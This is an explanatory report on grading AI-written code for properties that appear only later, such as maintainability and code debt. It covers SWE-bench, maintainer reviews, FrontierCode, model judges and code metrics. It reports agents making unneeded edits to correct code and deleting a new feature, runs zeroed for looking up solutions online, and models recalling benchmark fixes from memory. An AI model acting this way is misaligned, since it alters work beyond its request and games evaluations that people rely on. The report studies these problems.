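# Grading AI Outputs on Properties That Only Show Up Later

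## What tests at delivery measure and what they leave out

Most evaluations of AI systems grade an output once, when the system delivers it. For computer code, the grader is usually a set of automated tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. If every test passes, the code counts as correct. This approach, called outcome-based evaluation, checks whether the result is correct at delivery but not how the output is put together.

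Code tends to stay in use long after delivery. People fix it, extend it and run it on new data, and some faults come to light only then. Latent quality means the properties of an output that grading at delivery misses but that affect later work on it or with it. Delayed-consequence evaluation tries to measure these properties by grading an output on what happens when somebody changes, extends, reruns or relies on it. Researchers have applied the idea mostly to code, and the meaning of their results depends on whether a later change went wrong because the earlier work was poorly structured or because it already contained an error that no test caught.

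### How SWE-bench grades a change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from GitHub issues and pull requests in open-source projects. An issue is a user's written bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a developer's proposed set of edits to the project's code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the developer's fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

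In each task the model receives the issue, about 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The model has no access to the tests used to grade the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two kinds of these hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the issue is fixed, so they check that the patch does what the issue asked for. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developer's fix, so they catch regressions, which are tests that passed before a change and fail after it. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, 40% have two or more, and the median task has 51 further tests that check the old behaviour. A patch succeeds only if it applies cleanly and all the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks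 solved.

The grade does not depend on the developer's own patch. A model may edit different files and solve the problem in a different way. Jimenez and colleagues count that freedom as an advantage, and it is one for finding out whether a model can fix bugs. But it also means that the structure of the model's patch has no effect on the score. The pass-to-pass tests come closest to measuring a consequence of the patch, but they check only that existing behaviour still works. Nothing in the grading measures how easily the next developer can work with the resulting code.

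SWE-bench is no longer a useful measure of the leading models. In 2023 the best model tested on it, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had screened, and by February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. That month OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting Verified scores. Reviewers had found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and every frontier model the company tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

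SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended, uses the same grading scheme, in which a patch must pass new tests without breaking old behaviour. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Many of the flaws in both benchmarks made the tests too strict, so correct work failed. Tests that cover too little of the request matter more for latent quality, because they let incomplete fixes pass. Human engineers flagged this problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks and an AI-assisted review in only 4.1%, which suggests that such gaps are hard to spot even for reviewers looking for them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) notes that testing is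 rarely exhaustive, so a patch can pass the original benchmark's tests and still not do what the developers expected. Project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

Better tests would catch more of the incomplete fixes, but they would leave a second gap open. Imagine a test suite so thorough that only fully correct programs pass. Two such programs get the same grade even if one takes an hour to extend and the other takes a week. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, describe a pair of this sort, a brittle hard-coded fix and a clean, extensible one, whose difference becomes visible only when new requirements arrive. (A hard-coded fix may of course also be wrong on inputs that nobody tested, which is the first gap again.)

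### Maintainability and technical debt

Software engineers call the missing property maintainability. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023) divides software product quality into nine characteristics. One is functional suitability, which includes giving accurate results and is roughly what hidden tests measure. Maintainability is a separate characteristic with five parts. The reference page *Maintainability* gives the standard's earlier and still widely used definition: how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system to improve it, correct it or adapt it to changes in its environment and requirements.

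- Modularity: the program consists of separate components, so that a change to one has minimal impact on the others.
- Reusability: people can use a part of it in more than one system, or to build something else.
- Analysability: a maintainer can work out what an intended change would affect, why something failed, or which parts to modify.
- Modifiability: a maintainer can change the program efficiently without introducing defects or lowering its quality.
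- Testability: people can set criteria for the program and run tests that show whether it meets them.

The 2023 edition, as quoted by the software-architecture site arc42, specifies modification "by the intended maintainers". This addition matters now that the maintainer may be a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository by itself. Code that is easy for an agent to change could be hard for a person, or the reverse, so a finding about maintainability applies to the kind of maintainer who took part in the study. A note to the same definition allows maintainability to be read as either a capability of the product or the quality that maintainers experience while they work on it. An evaluator can study the capability by examining the code, but needs somebody to change the code to study the experience.

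ISO's draft companion standard on measurement (2026) proposes measuring modularity by counting the components that have no impact on others and the modules whose complexity stays under a set limit. For modifiability, it proposes comparing the time each modification took with the time expected, and calculating the share of modifications finished on schedule without causing a failure.

Technical debt is the related idea that shortcuts in code add to the cost of later work. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. In a passage quoted by Avgeriou (2017), Cunningham compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and time spent on "not-quite-right code" is the interest. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) reports that a seminar of researchers and practitioners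 defined technical debt as design or implementation constructs that are "expedient in the short term" but "can make future changes more costly or impossible". The principal is what the shortcut saved, or what it would now cost to build the thing properly. The interest is the extra cost the shortcut adds to later work.

Avgeriou and colleagues note that teams often take on technical debt unintentionally and mostly notice it during maintenance. They define it as affecting only internal qualities, chiefly maintainability, so a defect such as printing a wrong total is not in itself technical debt.

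### A tax rate in nine places

Two hypothetical programs print a monthly sales report for a shop. Nine figures in the report, including the invoice totals and refunds, depend on the same 20% tax rate. The first program sets the rate only in the function `tax(sale)`, which all nine calculations call. The second repeats the rate in each calculation. At delivery, both programs print identical reports, pass the same 12 tests and have no faults.

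Then the tax rate starts to vary by region, staying at 20% in the north and dropping to 15% in the south. Each sale record already includes its region, so the only addition both programs need is a table of rates by region. The first program needs one more edit, inside `tax(sale)`, to look up the rate, for a total of 2. The second needs nine more, for a total of 10.

Making ten edits is tedious, but the bigger problem is the risk of missing one. Suppose whoever makes the change gets each calculation right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The first program would then be right 98% of the time, and the second about 83% of the time (0.98⁹).

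Suppose the missed calculation is the one for refunds. A text search for `0.20` finds the other eight, but the ninth works out the refund with tax included, as `price * 1.20`, so the search misses it. When a southern customer returns goods priced at 200 before tax, the report shows a refund of 240 instead of 230. Northern refunds are still right. The 12 old tests all happen to use northern sales, so they still pass, and the new tests pass too if they check only invoice totals. The change goes out with an unnoticed error. In the language of debt, the principal was the few minutes the author saved by typing the number wherever it was needed, and the interest is eight extra edits and a wrong refund.

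The example favors the first program in one respect, because its function already takes the region. If the function had taken only the price, `tax(price)`, the maintainer would have had to edit all nine calls as well as the table and the function. That makes 11 edits, one more than the messy program needs, although a forgotten call would then crash instead of printing a wrong figure. How good a structure is therefore depends partly on which change comes along, which makes it hard to grade in advance.

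### Errors already present and correct code that is costly to change

At delivery the second program had code debt, which is the extra work or risk in later changes that comes from how correct code is structured. After the botched change it also has an inherited failure, an error left by earlier work that the next task starts from. Code debt can lead to inherited failures, but they can also occur in well-structured code. If the first program had left the tax out of refunds from the start, and none of the 12 tests included a refund, it would have been wrong at delivery even though its tax rate was set in one place.

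*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for coding agents. The researchers gave agents series of tasks from the histories of real projects and ran each later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier code and once from the agent's own.

In one case, an agent's mistake on one task caused it to fail the next. The first task was to add a helper to python_unidiff, a library that reads patches, that would read a patch from a string. The developer had made the string behave like an open file. The agent split it into lines instead, which dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The agent never learned of this. When the next task asked for the main constructor to accept strings too, the agent read its own line-splitting code, reused it and failed again. The same agent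 solved the second task when it started from the developer's version.

Their other case resembles the tax rate example. In parse_crontab, a library for schedule strings, the agent had to make the code work under Python 3, which lacks a command the library used. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later commits from the project's history added code that relied on the module-wide definition. As a result, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests in a task about weekday names. The failures were in code unrelated to weekdays.

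It is hard to say whether the agent's change was code debt or an error that the tests missed. Pan and colleagues present both changes as functionally correct, which would make it code debt, but they also write that the agent left a module-wide requirement unmet, which would make it an error. The case also somewhat favours the developer's version, because the later code came from people who already had the definition at hand. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports a similar instance, in which human and agent code both pass the first tests but the next change succeeds only on the human code. It often traces such differences to subtle behavioural effects that complexity and verbosity do not fully capture. Structural weaknesses and untested errors are harder to tell apart in real repositories than in the tax example.

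Inherited failures and code debt still need to be distinguished because they call for different measurements. To find inherited failures, an evaluator runs more tests on the earlier work, including the tests from every earlier task. To measure code debt, the evaluator takes two correct versions of the code, assigns the same change to comparable developers or agents, and compares their success, time or cost. If one version already contains an error, the comparison mixes the effects of that error with those of code debt. Tests can establish correctness only for the behavior they cover, a limit that Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so an untested error in the starting code will look like code debt in the result.

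Inherited failures and code debt also need different remedies. A team handles inherited failures by keeping the tests from earlier tasks, running them after every change and fixing what breaks while the cause is still recent. It reduces code debt by restructuring the code, for instance by moving the tax rate into one function. More tests might have caught the wrong refund, but they would not have reduced ten edits to two, and a tidier structure would not have fixed a refund formula that was wrong from the beginning.

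### Waiting, simulating and predicting

The most direct way to grade latent quality is to record, over the months after delivery, how often people rewrite the code and how many bugs they trace to it. This evidence comes from real use, but it arrives late, perhaps after a newer model has replaced the one that wrote the code. Nobody controls who changes which code, so a program that no one changes for a year may be well built or merely unused.

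Simulating a later change is quicker than waiting for one. The evaluator picks a change, such as adding a regional tax rate, and has someone make it immediately. This is called a modification task, or a follow-on task if a new agent or person starts from the earlier output. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) argue that the time a developer needs for such a task is a useful stand-in for maintainability, since more maintainable code should take less effort to change. The result depends on which change the evaluator picks. With the `tax(price)` version of the first program, raising the rate from 20% to 21% would take one edit rather than nine, but adding the regional rate would take 11 rather than 10.

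A proxy is something that can be measured now, without changing the code, to stand in for the later outcome. One kind is a static metric, a number computed from the code's text without running it, such as the amount of duplication. Another is the judgement of an experienced reviewer, who would probably object to nine copies of a tax rate. Proxies take little time or money to measure, but someone has to show that they predict later costs. Avgeriou and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this in 2016. In their examples from industry, the most significant debt came from design trade-offs, which measurements of code quality do not detect.

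The idea also applies to work other than code. A design for a metal plate can look right on screen but have holes in the wrong places once someone widens the plate, if its author typed in the hole positions instead of tying them to the width. A document can read well but cause problems when someone updates a figure that appears in four places, or acts on a claim that the cited source does not support. A data pipeline, a chain of scripts that turns raw files into finished tables, can give correct results this month and wrong ones next month, without reporting an error, when the incoming file has an extra column.

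## Expert and model review of finished work

An experienced reviewer can object to code that passes every test. Open-source projects rely on maintainers, developers with authority over a project's code, to read each pull request before merging it into the main version. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used maintainers' judgement to check scores on SWE-bench Verified. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

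### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The study recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written for these issues and that the projects had merged at the time. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

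The review differed from a real one in two ways. The maintainers could not use continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every proposed change, because it was not available for such old versions of the code. They had to trust that the patches had passed the tests. They also agreed to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. For the main results, they reviewed only patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

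The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them pass the tests and had once been merged. Most of the rejected patches came close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR attributes part of this to personal judgement in the last stretch of a review. The same strictness presumably lowers the models' acceptance rates too, so the study divides each model's rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%, because 34% is half the human rate. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

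After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Based on these two gaps, about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and the study's error margins don't include that uncertainty. A rough 95% interval is 55% to 81%, which would put the maintainers' adjusted average between 28% and 41%, still well below 58%. A harder problem is that the agents had one attempt, while the human patches had usually gone through rounds of comments and revision before the projects merged them. The adjustment corrects for strict reviewers but not for this difference.

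The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether their larger gaps reflect stricter project standards or stricter reviewers.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores from older to newer models, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that was not state of the art when it was released, reduces the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the difference has the opposite sign.

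### Errors and poor structure among the rejections

The maintainers' reasons fall into three main groups. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Others solved the issue but broke other code. A third group failed at the core function because they did not resolve the issue or had bugs.

All three kinds turned up among patches that had passed every hidden test. So some of what the tests missed was plain error that better tests could have caught. If the projects had merged the patches with those errors, the next developer would have started with broken code. A rejection for code quality is closer to a prediction of code debt, though it also covers matters of style that may never cause much trouble.

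The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely moved, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Each rejection has only one main reason, so the figures don't measure how often a patch was both wrong and badly built.

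METR expects that better prompting, or a chance to respond to comments, would fix many of the quality problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The models are also several generations old.

An earlier and smaller comparison by METR (2025) held the agent to more of a project's usual requirements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged none of them ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the maintainers' tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. The 11 failing attempts had these faults at similar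 rates, except for errors in the core function, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

Missing tests are a good example of latent quality. They do no harm at delivery, but the next person to change the code gets no warning of a regression. The March 2026 study had its maintainers ignore missing tests, so the gap it found is probably smaller than a full review would have shown.

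The staff also estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing attempts mergeable, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. This comes closer to measuring the remaining work than a yes-or-no verdict does, but METR calls the estimates very rough. Nobody made the repairs, and the reviewers had not written the original fixes.

### Accepted work that does not do its job

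Maintainers miss errors too. A reviewer may find a speed claim plausible, but only measurement can confirm it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster or lighter. Of 30 such fixes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

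Another weakness of counting merges in real projects is that a project may close a pull request for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. It separated agents' failures from rejections that came from the project's workflow or had no recorded reason, and concluded that outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent. A merged pull request may also not be entirely the agent's work, since reviewers sometimes add their own commits. An arranged review like the one in March 2026 avoids most of these problems, because a reviewer reads every patch and gives a reason for each rejection.

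### Valid work that tests reject

Tests can also fail good work, as OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 audited problems. In 35.5% of them, the tests required an implementation detail that the issue did not specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions outside the scope of the issue.

In one task, the issue was a request for pylint's diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check anything. In another task, the tests cover all three bugs that the developer's pull request fixed in the mathematics library sympy, but the task description mentions only one of them.

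The auditors found serious flaws in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those they reviewed and about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. More of the 500 may have serious flaws, since nobody audited the rest in the same way.

The comparison with maintainers assumes that they would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. If the tests rejected many valid patches, the 24.2-point gap would be too large. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. However, the 31 patches were not a random sample, and one case in 27 is weak evidence on which to base a correction.

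Reviewers of the tests did not always agree either. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them, while panels of five engineers per task confirmed 249. In 74% of cases, the engineers' labels for the kind of flaw overlapped with the agents'.

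### Maintainers' standards as a rubric

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is the closest thing to a repeat of the maintainer study with 2026 models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the criteria they would apply to a pull request for each, spending more than 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, which is a criterion that a maintainer would refuse to merge without. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

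When an agent picks a different function name than the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests to fit, so a good solution need not fail because of a mismatch like the `get_annotation` one described above. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, a requirement that would have exposed the useless tests in the merged performance fixes. For more subjective qualities such as readability, a language model compares the patch with a written criterion.

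In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter criteria and larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on the new version, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Four other models fell further, from 47–50% to 24–29%. The stricter criteria, the larger tasks, or both may have exposed weaknesses that version 1.1 missed.

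These scores are not acceptance rates and do not continue the March 2026 figures. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, the revised version also now gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up a solution. The main drawback for comparing errors with structural problems is that a single score combines both. A model can get zero for a wrong result or for a correct patch that changes files it should have left alone.

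### Language models as reviewers

Maintainers' time is scarce, so evaluators increasingly ask language models to rate code instead. They usually check such a model by measuring how often it agrees with experts, but experts often disagree with each other about maintainability. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine developers each rated 20 pieces of code and three restructured versions of each by responding to statements such as "I feel comfortable adding new features into this code". Their agreement averaged about 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a model that matched one developer perfectly would still disagree with the others. The developers preferred the restructured versions, but their ratings were predictions of how later work would go.

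Agreement is much higher on narrow questions. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects, people and a model checked the same submissions for violations of explicit requirements. The model's verdict matched the human majority 85.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply about 49% agreement by chance. The model's scores for readability and organisation also correlated strongly with people's scores.

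Everyday preferences are harder to predict. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model judges pairs of outputs from code completion, requested edits and programming chats. A developer had already picked a favourite from each pair. On verdicts that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two outputs, the best judges beat chance by only 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge of completions, agreed with developers on 68% of these stable verdicts but only 56% overall. On a set of 30 examples, a majority of human annotators matched the original developer's choice in 67% to 83% of cases.

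Some of the disagreements between the judges and developers concern qualities that matter for later work. For completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. In chats, they liked long explanations, while developers liked short ones. Still, a developer choosing between two completions is thinking about the next few minutes, so the choice may be a poor guide to how much work the code will require in a year.

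Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, allows a cleaner test of whether models can judge quality apart from errors. Its contributors write in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Once a contribution passes that check, reviewers can focus on whether it is general enough, well named and documented, and consistent with the rest of the library. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 15,895 versions of contributions that had passed the project's build checks. They labelled a version ready if the project accepted it and not ready if the author later revised it or the project never merged it.

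OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, approved nearly every version in a balanced sample of 1,000, so it correctly identified 92% of the ready versions but only 12% of those that were not ready. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also caught 12% of the versions that were not ready, and it returned no usable answer on 44% of the sample. Giving the agents automatic style reports and the contributor's own description did not help. In a separate comparison, two smaller open models ranked the accepted version of a contribution above an earlier draft 51% and 49% of the time, which is about chance.

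Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record what happened to a contribution, not an independent assessment of its quality. For example, an author may revise a good version because a reviewer prefers a different name. No Mathlib experts attempted the same task with the same information, so nobody knows how well a person would do. Even with these limits, the result makes it hard to trust a model's approval as evidence that code is well built.

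Models can also change work that needs no changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents also had a report from an automatic checker that had found nothing to fix, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The agents without the report seem to have assumed that the code was wrong because they were asked to fix it.

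So the wording of the request can matter as much as the code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier research, in which judges' decisions changed with the model, task format and prompt design. Models can also overlook faults that a simple program would catch. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on code that combines two developers' conflicting edits. On 292 cases labelled by humans, every solution the judge approved was acceptable according to the labels, but it approved only 64.6% of the acceptable ones. Yet it accepted four of five solutions that failed an automatic check of the code's structure.

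These results favour giving a model specific criteria, as FrontierCode does, and using ordinary programs to check whatever they can. They give little support to asking a model whether code is maintainable. Agreement with experts would not prove the model's rating correct, because the experts are predicting too. A stronger check compares the rating with what happens when somebody changes the code. On BOBA-Bench, a benchmark built around follow-on tasks, models judging finished code were right only 53% of the time.

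### A forecast of later cost

A good reviewer can recognize when a later change could break code that works now, as one FrontierCode task shows. The task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, through which a C++ program should send all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. Since `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to that same channel, the output is the same as if every line went through the function. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is still a blocker. Lu and colleagues explain that the agent's code assumes `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to `std::cerr`, but a later change to the function could send its output elsewhere.

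Suppose the project's warnings later need to go to a file. If every line goes through `LOG_WARNING()`, one edit is enough. With the agent's version, the same edit would send only the first line of each long warning to the file, and the rest would still go to the screen until someone found and changed every remaining line. If the warnings are never redirected, the shortcut does no harm. The maintainer knows the project well enough to guess which future is more likely, so the objection is an informed forecast. Only having someone make the change would show how many minutes the shortcut adds and whether that person notices the stray lines.

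## Structural measures of code and whether they predict later cost

A program can compute a static metric for a large codebase in minutes and get the same result every time, which no human reviewer can do. But the metric is a useful proxy only if code that scores badly takes more work to change. Several studies from 2026 tested this, mostly with coding agents making the changes. Agents suit these tests because a new instance can repeat a change on another version of a program without remembering the first attempt.

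### What the common metrics count

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it equals the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. The score is a rough guide to how many tests the function needs. A function with three `if` statements scores 4 whether they are nested or follow one another, though most people find the nested version harder to read.

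SonarSource, the company that makes the code checker SonarQube, designed cognitive complexity to capture that difference. Each break in the straight-line flow adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, while three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Duplication is usually measured as the share of lines that belong to a block repeated elsewhere. Detectors ignore very short matches, because otherwise almost any program would look duplicated, so they would miss the nine copies of the 20% tax rate in the sales report described earlier. The two versions of that report would also have the same complexity, so none of these three metrics would show that one version needs 2 edits and the other 10.

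The Maintainability Index, which dates from the early 1990s, combines several counts into one score. Its usual form is:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(L)

Here G is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is volume, which is the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. Higher scores are better. Many tools rescale the score to a range of 0 to 100, and some add credit for comments.

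The weights make the index mostly a measure of length. Doubling both V and L lowers the score by 21.4 × ln(2), or about 15 points, while ten extra decision points lower it by only 2.3.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeHealth, a commercial metric from CodeScene, which sells code analysis tools. CodeHealth scores each file from 1 to 10 based on the number and severity of its code smells, patterns that experienced developers associate with trouble. The tool detects 25 smells in Python, including deep nesting, functions with too many arguments and duplicated logic. CodeScene considers files that score 9 or more healthy and puts files below 4 in its worst category. The formula is proprietary.

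Some structural faults barely affect any of these numbers. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes asking agents to add a feature to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. One agent wrote functions that required an access token, although the token was supposed to be optional. When the compiler rejected a call that might not have a token, the agent changed the call to send an empty string in that case. That worked, but every other call needed the same workaround, and an empty string now meant "no token". The better fix was to mark the token as optional by adding a question mark to the function's declaration. The two fixes differ little in length or complexity.

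### Better style, lower Maintainability Index

Metrics can also rank the same code in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues compared the code of 20 models with the developers' own on SWE-CI, in which agents develop a project over many rounds. They used only tasks that the model had solved, so the comparison excluded broken code. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index.

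Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' code tends to be "superficially clean but intrinsically complex". They also found that the models changed fewer lines than the developers, and they interpret the extra lines as an investment in better structure.

Other explanations are possible. Because the index depends heavily on length, moving half of a long file into a new one raises the score of what remains by about 15 points, even if no function becomes simpler. Developers who create new files could therefore score better while changing more lines. The developers' versions also include all their work over an average of 233 days, including any restructuring that no test required. The agents had instructions to make only the changes needed to meet each round's requirements, so they may have produced worse structure partly because they followed those instructions.

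The comparison shows that good style scores are a poor guide to the Maintainability Index, but not that the models' lower scores made any later change harder.

### Checks written for one design decision

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a separate structural check for each task, whereas general metrics apply the same count to every program. The benchmark has 21 small C++ projects, each built around a design decision that matters as the code grows. They cover nine dimensions of maintainability, such as keeping changes local, reusing existing code, limiting dependencies between modules and making code easy to test. In 11 of the projects, the model has to make a series of changes, each on top of its own earlier work. A solution passes only if it satisfies both hidden functional tests of its behaviour and hidden structural checks of its source code.

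The first case concerns a function, `add(a, b)`, that other parts of the project call. The model has to make it work for ordinary whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers. It can write a separate definition for each type of number, identical except for the type's name, or it can write a template, a single definition from which the compiler produces a version for whatever type a caller uses. Both approaches give the right sums and pass the functional tests. The structural check requires a general definition such as a template and allows at most one definition for a specific type.

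Zhu and colleagues ran the case on 23 configurations, each a model combined with a way of running it. They report that 17 wrote separate definitions and failed only the structural check, but a table in the same paper gives the number as 13.

If the project later needs a fifth type of number, the template needs no change, while the separate definitions need only one more line. The template has a drawback, though, because it also accepts two pieces of text and joins them, whereas with the separate definitions the compiler would reject that call. A maintainer could reasonably prefer either version.

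Of the 483 outcomes, 175 passed both the functional tests and the structural check, and 64 passed only the functional tests. So about 27% of the 239 working solutions failed the structural check, and a few cases account for most of these failures. The other 244 outcomes failed the functional tests or did not compile. The agents could read the project but not run any code, which probably made these errors more common.

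Models passed 53.5% of the single-change cases but only 20.6% of those with a series of changes. Cases about limiting dependencies were the hardest, with 2 passes in 46 attempts. These rates count functional and structural failures together, so they do not measure how much of the difficulty came from structure.

Some checks are also quite literal. One task asks for a narrower view of some data, and the check looks for a new type whose name fits the project's existing pattern, such as `SortView`. Zhu and colleagues argue that this tests whether the model followed the project's design and is not a preference about names. It still resembles the SWE-bench Verified test that required a function called `get_annotation`. More importantly, a failed check records the benchmark designers' prediction that the code will be harder to change, not a measurement of the extra work. A maintainer's objection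 in a review is the same kind of prediction.

### The same task on clean and messy code

Testing such a forecast requires two versions of a program that behave the same but differ in structure. Real projects rarely come in pairs like that, so Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* Both authors work for SonarSource, which has a commercial interest in showing that clean code is beneficial, and they defined cleaner code as code that breaks fewer SonarQube rules.

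For three of the company's private projects, agents turned clean code into messy code. They merged small functions into the code that called them, duplicated logic and added code that did nothing. For three public projects, agents cleaned up messy code by fixing the issues SonarQube listed, one module at a time. The agents ran the project's tests as they worked to check that its behaviour had not changed. In the pair with the largest difference, the clean version has 94 issues and the messy one has 2,825.

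The two methods changed the code differently. In one degraded project, cognitive complexity rose from 34.0 to 216.5 points per thousand lines. In genie, one of the cleaned projects, it fell only from 23.5 to 22.2, because splitting a long function moves most of its complexity elsewhere.

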